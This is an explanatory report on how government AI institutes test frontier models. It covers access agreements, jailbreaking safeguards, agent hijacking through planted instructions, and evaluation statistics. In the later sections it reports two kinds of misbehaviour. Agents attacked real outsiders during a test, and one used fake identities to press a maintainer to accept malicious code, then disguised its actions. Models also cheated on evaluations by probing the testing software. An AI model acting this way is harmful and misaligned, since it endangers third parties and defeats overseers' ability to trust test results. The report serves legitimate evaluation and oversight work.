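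CAISI tests models on a very small budget, which The Star puts at about $10 million for 2026. At the exchange rate the newspaper uses, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much, although most of the companies being tested are based in the United States. The comparison slightly understates American spending because CAISI's budget excludes experts on loan from other agencies.

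The National Security Agency (NSA), another tester, is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department that collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It knows far more than NIST about attacking computers, and it can keep secrets. But it also has an interest in exploiting the software flaws that a powerful model can find, and it does not usually publish its methods. Companies sign agreements with CAISI, whose taskforce has included the NSA since 2024. Executive Order 14409 has since given the NSA its own role. The request to keep models from Britain came from the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House, so CAISI does not make the final decision on who tests American models.

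### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act. The office is part of the Commission's digital department and reported having more than 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy officers. Its main job is to check whether companies comply with the Act, which requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report to the office on how they do it.

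The office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access. However, the Act applies to models on the European market, so the office can more easily examine a model after release than before. It also still buys in much of its testing expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance in testing for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. AISI has a larger testing staff than the office but no legal powers.

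### The other institutes

| Body | Began | Where it sits | Leading models before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2023 | Cabinet Office | Tests them by voluntary agreement |
| US CAISI | 2023 | NIST, Commerce Department | Tests them by voluntary agreement |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Legal powers centre on models already on the market |
| Japan | 2024 | A state agency for information technology | Mainly writes guidance |
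| Singapore | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Mainly research and joint tests |
| South Korea | 2024 | A state electronics research institute | Mainly research and joint tests |
| Canada | 2024 | Federal industry department | Mainly funds research |
| India | 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry, with universities | Mainly research |
| Australia | 2026 | Federal industry department | Too new to have a record |
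| China | 2025 | An association of existing laboratories | Mainly research; a separate regulator vets chatbots |

Several of these institutes are closer to research programmes than to inspectorates. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and much of the institute's work is giving grants to academics. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre with S$50 million in funding. India's institute distributes projects among universities. Japan's institute has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming that help companies test their own systems.

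Australia budgeted about A$30 million for its institute, which agreed in May 2026 to share research and testing methods with AISI. Germany's institute is also new. In June 2026 the German and British governments issued a joint statement on working together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. It is too early to know whether companies will give the German institute unreleased models. It may have to wait, since no institute outside Britain and the United States received Mythos Preview in April.

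China's AI safety association, which the country presented to foreign governments in 2025, links universities, state research bodies and laboratories that study many of the same dangers as AISI. China's internet regulator has also required companies since 2023 to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Officials therefore test unreleased systems and can keep them off the market, but they mainly check for forbidden content, including political content, so a chatbot that would greatly help a hacker could still pass.

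Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. Most were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying what companies do. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment may miss classified work, but few of the 24 countries are likely to have large secret programmes for testing AI.

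### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China did not join. By February 2026 the group had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". It met in Seoul that July to continue work on best practice in evaluation.

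In the network's joint tests, several institutes run the same tasks on the same model, then look at where their results differ and why. This is useful because two institutes that get different scores from the same model cannot both be right about its abilities. The first exercise, in 2024, used a version of Meta's Llama. The second tested models in ten languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The third, published in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information.

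But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need a company's permission. Sharing an unreleased model is much harder. A company that trusts AISI with its most valuable product has not agreed to send it to nine other governments, and some of the results would draw on secrets that the governments would not share with each other. The network has no authority over companies or its own members. In September 2026 one founding member asked its companies to keep their models from another, and the network could not prevent it.

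Some pairs of countries cooperate more closely. The memorandum that Britain and the United States signed in April 2024 also covers sharing access to models and lending each other staff. In July 2026 the two countries published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which found that the model's cyber abilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Small countries may do better to use that expertise than to set up weak testing bodies of their own.

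### Distance from companies and from ministers

These bodies are publicly funded but still have some ties to the industry. Companies including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business contribute to a £27 million fund that AISI runs for research on AI alignment. That money goes to outside researchers rather than to AISI's testers, so it is a minor concern.

Dependence on the companies for access is a bigger problem, and both AISI and CAISI have other reasons to stay on good terms with them. CAISI is the industry's "primary point of contact" in the American government for testing and research on commercial AI. When the British government announced AISI's new name in 2025, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services and speed up economic growth. Since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has been responsible for AISI and for getting the civil service to use more AI,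 so the same department examines the companies' products and encourages officials to adopt them.

There is some evidence that AISI has not become more lenient as a result. On 28 September 2026, while its access was in doubt, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A tester eager to please would have waited a few weeks to publish. However, this does not rule out that AISI has withheld other findings.

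Staff also move between the companies and the testers. This is hard to avoid because few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model, and a government that refused to hire from the companies would test badly. Such hiring can cause conflicts of interest and political trouble. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as director of CAISI after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Axios does not give the reason, but an agency that can lose its director that quickly is not well protected from political pressure.

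AISI has no stronger formal protection. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair and advises the government's AI taskforce. Such a double role brings technical findings to the prime minister quickly, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell scientific judgements from political ones.

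The letter that AISI's directors sent to Burnham in November is similarly ambiguous evidence of the institute's independence. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed him on the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter on the day he called for an international agreement. They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. The warning was uncomfortable, but it supported what the prime minister wanted to say. A letter that contradicted him would be a harder test of independence, and he would have been under no obligation to release it.

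Institutes that are more independent of ministers, such as Singapore's, which is based at a university, have so far had less to test. This may be partly because companies are reluctant to send a dangerous model to a university, and partly because professors can't ask for as much as a prime minister can. The two bodies with the best access to unreleased models are ones that a government can reorganise at will, as Burnham did with AISI in his first week in office.

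## How does a government test a model before release?

US AISI and UK AISI published the first detailed accounts of the procedure in late 2024, in joint reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both models are long out of date, and the tests have become harder to build and riskier to run, but the reports are still a good guide to the order of the steps.

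### The agreement

Before testing starts, the company and the government agree who may use the model, what they may do with it and who may see the results. Companies worry most about leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that stays active after the evaluation ends. The project, which Google supported, deals with private evaluators, but a government office with access to several companies' unreleased models is probably an even more attractive target for spies.

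The United States has set rules that reflect these worries. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* says that, under Executive Order 14409, agencies that receive a model must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk", the danger that their own staff leak or misuse it. AISI groups its staff by level of access and keeps a list of names for each group. It uses one code name for each main company and another for each test, so that a stray email does not reveal that a company has a new model.

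AISI wants to keep its tests secret too, so it asks companies to guarantee that they will not log them. But a company that can't see the questions also can't point out a badly designed one, or notice if someone at the institute misuses the model. CAISI has been looking for technical solutions to such problems, and in March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov.

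### What the testers receive

Testers can draw very different conclusions from the same failed task, depending on their access. The table uses the access levels that Charnock and colleagues describe, but lists the ordinary product and a version with reduced safeguards separately, while they group both under black-box access.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude | What they may still miss |
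|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send prompts and read answers, with safeguards on | What a typical user could get from the product | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Reduced safeguards | The same, with a model that seldom refuses, and sometimes its raw chain of thought | Whether the model failed because it refused or because it lacked the ability | Abilities that their prompts did not bring out |
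| Grey-box | See the probabilities behind each word and train the model further on their own data | A more precise score from fewer tries, and a better estimate of the model's upper limit | Problems that show only in the model's internal activity |
| White-box | Read and alter the internal activity, and control how further training works | Whether there are signs of a hidden ability or a planted flaw | Anything their methods cannot yet interpret |

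Testers can judge how much a model's safety depends on its safeguards if they have both the customer version and a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests. The safeguards matter less if the helpful-only version can't carry out a dangerous task even with expert prompting. If it can, the safety of the release depends on the safeguards, and testers need the customer version to find out how well they work.

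Company documents also help testers. A list of topics that the company removed from the training data suggests what the model may not know, and the hidden instructions that the company gives its product may explain an odd refusal. AISI also asks for the company's own test results. If the company's staff got a model to solve 60% of a set of tasks and the government's testers got it to solve 30%, the testers probably set something up badly.

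In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the company keeps private. Governments have therefore based their conclusions mainly on what models write and do.

Test results also depend on which version is tested. The version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, and the institutes made no claims about how any other version would perform, including the one customers received.

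### How long they have

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The American order provides for up to 30 days of access, or about 21 business days, so its maximum is close to the European minimum. Actual tests have often been much shorter. In 2025, for example, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had only a week.

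In *Early lessons*, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) set out three tiers of testing to ration its time. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and a written report. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two on tailored prompts, new attacks and a close reading of individual successes and failures. Only the most concerning results lead to full expert red-teaming and experiments with human volunteers, which can take several weeks. AISI described these tiers as an ideal it had not reached. If the automated tests miss an ability, staff won't run the slower tests that might have found it.

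AISI saves time by preparing before the model arrives. Its staff write down the methods, the scoring rules and the kinds of claims they expect to make, and draft the report without the results. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, also makes it harder for testers to see the scores first and then choose the analysis that gives the most striking answer.

Another option is to do most of the work on an earlier, similar model and use the final days to check for differences, though nobody has a precise way to tell when two models are similar enough. Lengthening the test has a related problem. If the company keeps changing its model during those 20 business days, the testers may end up with results for a version that nobody will release.

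### From a risk to a task

AISI prioritizes the risks that could do the most harm and those that a government has special knowledge of. Its staff then work out how the harm might happen. An attacker who wants to disrupt a hospital, for example, might have to find a flaw in its software, exploit it, and move through the network undetected. The testers need tasks for each step, because a model that is poor at one kind of hacking may be good at another. They also need to decide who the attacker is. If they are worried about beginners, they should use prompts that a beginner could write.

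For most of these tasks, the model works as an agent. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated computer called a sandbox and sends back the result. This continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit, which was 100 messages in the American cyber test of o1.

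**Cyberattacks.** In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the agent has to break in and find it. Scoring is easy because the agent either submits the right string or does not. AISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 47 such challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition, so the testers knew how human competitors had done. AISI and outside experts wrote the other 32 privately, which made the model less likely to have seen the answers in training. Reviewers rated each task's difficulty by the skill a person would need, from technical non-expert to veteran of the field.

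These challenges are shorter than a real attack. AISI now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out many steps in sequence. A range is more realistic but takes more work to build. If an agent gets stuck early, testers also learn little about its skill at the later steps, though they can recover some of that information by giving credit for each stage.

**Chemical and biological weapons.** Testers can't safely ask a model to help make a weapon and then try out its instructions, so they test related skills. The American institute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set on practical biology that covered reading figures and tables, working with DNA sequences and finding errors in laboratory procedures. Scientists with PhD-level expertise had answered the same questions, providing a human score for comparison. However,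 the questions concern ordinary research, and a model can sometimes find a multiple-choice answer by eliminating the others. AISI prefers to add open questions, which a second AI model marks using a scheme written by experts. AISI also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biological abilities but did not publish the findings.

An uplift study is a more direct test because it estimates how much the model helps people, which a quiz can't do. One group attempts a harmless laboratory task with the model, another attempts it with only ordinary tools such as internet search, and testers compare the results. These studies need many volunteers and careful design, so testers can't run a new one for every release.

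**Autonomy.** The institutes give an agent the kind of work that a software engineer or AI researcher does. In 2024 AISI's tasks included repairing small software libraries and writing a program to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. In 2025 it added tasks that test the abilities a model would need to copy itself onto other computers.

All of these tasks measure what a model can do when someone asks. AISI has since developed tests of what models do unasked, such as whether a coding agent sabotages the safety research it is helping with. In these tests, testers have to give the model an opportunity to misbehave without telling it to, and the result means little if the model has worked out that the situation is artificial.

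### Inspect, and the case for shared tools

AISI runs its tests on Inspect, software it wrote and released as open source in spring 2024. An Inspect test has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model (including any tools it may use), and a scoring method. A tester can run the same test on different models. Inspect can run the agent loop, limit how long an agent works, and keep a transcript of every step.

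Hurel and colleagues note that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Writing new software for each one would have taken much of the available time. Shared software also makes disagreements easier to explain, because two institutes that get different scores using the same tasks and code can look for the cause in their prompts or settings. For the o1 test, the American institute adapted the Cybench exercises to run with Inspect's agents and fixed errors in some of the exercises.

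AISI can publish Inspect and still keep its most sensitive tests secret, because the tests are separate from the software that runs them. AISI has also released dozens of less sensitive tests, tools for building sandboxes, and a program called Inspect Scout for searching transcripts. An error in a shared tool can affect everyone's results at once, so agreement between two institutes that both use Inspect is weaker evidence than it looks. Open code lets anyone look for such errors, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

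### Getting the model to do its best

A model's success on a test is easier to interpret than its failure. If a model breaks into a test system, it has that ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, though it may not succeed in a different setting. If it fails, testers have to rule out a poor prompt, a broken tool or a limit that stopped the model too early before concluding that it lacks the ability.

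In 2024 the institutes' staff first ran the model on a separate set of practice tasks, read through its attempts, and adjusted the prompts and tools before the scored test. Even so, o1 kept making errors when it called tools or formatted its answers, so the staff gave it simple ways to recover from mistakes, went back to the practice tasks, and then ran the whole test again. A tester with only a few days might have had to publish the first scores.

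Reading transcripts also uncovers scoring mistakes. During the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, AISI's staff found that ambiguous instructions had led the agent to submit some captured flags in the wrong format, and they counted those attempts as successes. False successes have become a bigger concern. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a correct flag may no longer show that a model did the intended work.

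A real attacker can also help the model. To imitate this, AISI's experts took some tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed and gave it hints, or stepped in when it went off course, to find out how little help it needed. A model that completes nine-tenths of an attack and then needs one hint from a professional is much more dangerous to a hospital than its score of zero suggests.

Testers now pay more attention to how much computing power they let an agent use. In both 2024 tests, the institutes spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks, and warned that this might understate the models' abilities. AISI's later work supports the warning, finding that raising the usual limits changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and even how fast the best models seem to be improving. A score therefore reflects what a model can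 do on the tester's budget, and a criminal gang or a foreign state may have a larger budget.

### Keeping the test contained

The better testers are at bringing out a model's abilities, the more harm the model could do during the test. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models. It switched off the companies' cyber filters and gave the agents access to the open internet, which was then common practice. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

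The test was partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the intended solution would not work. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. No system was monitoring the agents as they worked, so AISI's security team discovered the activity from unusual network traffic.

AISI has since decided that its staff must justify internet access for each test. It is also adding finer controls on where agents can connect, monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and checks that each task has a solution. Real attackers use the internet, though, so a test without internet access may underestimate what a model could do for them. Testers can partly make up for this by copying tools and websites into the sandbox, but they have to guess in advance which ones an agent will need.

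### Attacking the safeguards

To test a model's safeguards, testers start with a list of requests that the model should refuse. AISI's lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included a private set on criminal activity, written in consultation with the Home Office. Testers first make the requests plainly and count how often the model refuses. Then they add a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the safeguards, and count how often the model complies on one attempt and on several.

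Measuring only whether a model complies can mislead, because some jailbreaks impair a model so much that its answers are useless. AISI checked for this by applying its jailbreak to difficult but harmless science questions. If the model answers these as well as it normally does, the jailbreak has probably left its abilities intact. The American institute instead had another AI model rate the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, after comparing that model's ratings with 50 that people had made.

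In 2024 the institutes mostly reused existing attacks, some of which they had developed against the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that resisted these could still have been vulnerable to new ones. Experts now put more effort into finding new attacks, and in February 2026 AISI described an automated method of generating "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have helped by giving AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work, their known weaknesses and the scores they assign to particular messages. Few real attackers would have so much information, but a patient one might eventually find the same weaknesses without it.

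Skilled testers may break almost any safeguard if they have long enough, so a pass or fail result is not very informative. The time and expertise they needed better indicate how many other people could do the same.

### What sixty tries can show

Suppose a model solves 30 of 60 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of some larger class, the best estimate of its success rate on that class is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 37% to 63%. Halving this range would take about 240 tasks, and a good cyber task can take an expert a long time to write.

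If testers try 60 times to get a model to do something dangerous and never succeed, the true success rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, each try fails with probability 0.95, so 60 independent tries all fail with probability 0.95⁶⁰, which is about 5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* tries without a success.

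A rarer event is easier to miss. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The difficulty grows once millions of people use the product. If a safeguard fails once in every 10,000 harmful requests, testers who make 1,000 requests have only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, and would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. If users then make a million such requests, they will get about 100 harmful answers, even if they are no more skilled than the testers.

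A low success rate is more dangerous when an attacker can easily detect failure and try again. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can let an agent keep trying overnight, so a 1% success rate may be almost as useful as a high one. Someone following bad advice in a laboratory may lose weeks and expensive materials on each attempt, and may not know what went wrong.

All of these figures assume that the tries are independent, but often they aren't. The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 Cybench tasks, and on average 35% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had a 35% chance of success, o1 would have solved almost 99% of the tasks at least once. It solved 45%. Because o1 could do some tasks fairly reliably and never solved most of the others, the 400 attempts revealed much less about its general ability than 400 different tasks would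 have. The o1 report's error bars account for this by treating each task, rather than each attempt, as the unit, but they don't cover how the scores would change if the testers had designed the agent differently.

Expert testers can do better than these calculations suggest because they do not choose their attempts at random. They look for weak points and build on attacks that nearly worked, so 60 expert attempts may reveal more than thousands of random ones. But attackers also learn from each other, and a rare failure can become routine once someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Statistics can show when a test is too small to support a reassuring claim, but even a very large test may not cover attacks invented later.

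### Reporting back and testing again

Both institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before the 2024 releases, while the companies could still act on them. A company can often block a particular jailbreak by adjusting a filter, but it can't easily remove a model's knowledge of biology days before a launch, so it may have to add safeguards, limit who can use the model, or delay the release. Testers must also decide how much to disclose. If they give the company the exact prompts that worked, it can fix the problem faster, but it can also block only those prompts and leave close variations open. For weapons, a full explanation of why an answer is dangerous might reveal secret information, and in 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell companies about such findings.

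A repeat test after a fix should include the original attack and new ones. If the original still works, the fix has failed. Otherwise, testers still have to find out whether a slightly different attack works and whether the company has made the same change in the version it will release. Testers who have several versions of a filter can compare them directly. A company close to launch may not want to wait for this testing, and under a voluntary agreement it can release the model before the second test is finished. In 2024 the two institutes planned to do their more extensive testing after release.

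## What has government testing found, and has it changed anything?

Government testers have found serious flaws in the safeguards around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the companies have fixed many of them, some before release. The testers have also measured how fast models are improving at hacking and other dangerous work. But there is no public record of a company delaying a release because of the testers' findings.

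### Two years of rising scores

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the broadest published results, pooling tests of more than 30 models over two years. AISI ran most tasks ten times on each model and plotted the best score so far, without ranking companies. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. By late 2025 they completed about 50%. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could finish tasks normally requiring more than ten years' experience.

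In AISI's tests, models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Their success rate on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself onto other computers rose from 5% to 60%, though AISI had no evidence of a model trying this unprompted.

In biology, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with PhDs scored 38%. The best models have since beaten that score by as much as 60%, reaching about 61%. Another AISI experiment is better evidence of danger because it measured what people could do with a model's help. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded,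 about 54% of the model group would have. Writing a feasible protocol is still some way from carrying it out in a laboratory.

Safeguards improved too, though less evenly. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. Two models aren't enough to establish an industry trend, and the increase could still be small in absolute terms. If the first jailbreak took ten minutes, the second would take less than seven hours. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Its automated method of generating universal jailbreaks, from February 2026, may have made hours of expert effort a poorer measure of protection.

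AISI has since raised its estimate of how fast AI cyber capabilities are improving. It tracks a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by almost 6. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether they mark the start of a faster trend. The estimated doubling time is a weak basis for forecasting because it fell by about 40% in three months.

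Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the February figure is for 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An attacker willing to use more tokens could probably have achieved more.

The UK government promised to use the *Trends Report* to inform policy and guide its work with developers, but it is hard to trace any particular decision to the report.

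### Claude Mythos Preview and the simulated company

AISI's results on Claude Mythos Preview had a more visible effect. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

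Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on computers that control industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. GPT-5.5 had meanwhile become the second model to complete one of the ranges.

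Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If two versions both had a true success rate of 45%, their results over ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones may be partly luck. The result on Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

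A bigger doubt is how well the ranges represent real networks. AISI gave the model network access at the start, nobody defended the network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, notes that sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 does about as well on many cyber benchmarks and its launch did not cause a catastrophe. That is some evidence that test scores overstate the practical danger, though a model on general sale usually has filters that AISI switches off.

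AISI's published results did not cause Anthropic to restrict the model, because Anthropic had already done so. AISI may have influenced Anthropic privately. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI had access to both Mythos and the related Claude Fable before release, and that this access was used to identify risks in advance. Whether it influenced Anthropic is hard to judge without knowing which risks AISI identified or what Anthropic did about them.

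The effect on the British government is easier to see. Two days after AISI published, two ministers warned business leaders that new models could do work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). AISI's tests probably contributed to the warning, though Anthropic's announcement the week before would have been reason enough. Later that month, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. She announced plans to cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

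### Agents that attacked outsiders

AISI got its most alarming results on the later Mythos 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol by accident in July 2026, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5. During the hacking challenge, some agents acted against people outside the test without being asked to. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI admits that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on an alert human.

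The figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. But these aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thought the whole internet was part of the exercise would be less deceptive than its actions suggest, though just as dangerous to the people it contacted.

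The incident changed AISI's own practice more visibly than the companies'. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and strengthened its security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could not resume most of them until the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause lasted about two months, while companies were releasing new models every few weeks. AISI also built a new evaluation of unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains, the kind of attack Mythos 5 had attempted. This was the test in which GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than earlier OpenAI models. The test ran in a simulation, so nobody outside was at risk.

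Models also break the rules in ways that could distort their scores. They search the internet for solutions, attack machines other than the target, or probe the testing software for the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model examined for cheating tried it at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not cheat more often. Asking the models about their cheating was little help, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind every published capability result, and to the best of their knowledge successful cheating has not inflated any of them, though they could have missed cheating that left no obvious traces.

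### Chinese models, tested after release

CAISI's best-known public reports are on Chinese models, most of which it tests once anyone can download them, too late to affect the release.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on most of them, and the difference in security was larger. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

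That use of the findings is a reason for some caution, since CAISI's instructions include defending American companies abroad. But its reports on Chinese models aren't simply dismissive. CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Outsiders can check much of this because they can download the models.

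The timing was better for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between the two dates. This was the last point when a test could have affected the release, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.

The institutes found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, TechInformed reports. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits, while the leading American models achieved them in 20, according to The Decoder. Moonshot released the weights anyway. The company had made no promises to the institutes, and because it wants to compete with American models, it might welcome an official finding that its model can attack a small business.

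These results do help governments judge how much time a restriction gives defenders. A model that anyone could soon download completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did, although it was much less reliable and weaker at other tasks. More generally, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap keeps shrinking, holding back a dangerous model will give defenders less and less time to prepare.

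### The flaws that companies fixed

The best evidence that testing changes products comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack by CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for a user. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked it after release. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

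AISI's work with OpenAI took longer and began before release. From May 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and AISI then attacked them again. The two organisations met about once a week, and the testing continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, retrain its filters and correct the way it enforced its rules. One group of flaws let harmful material pass in or out without any filter examining it. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

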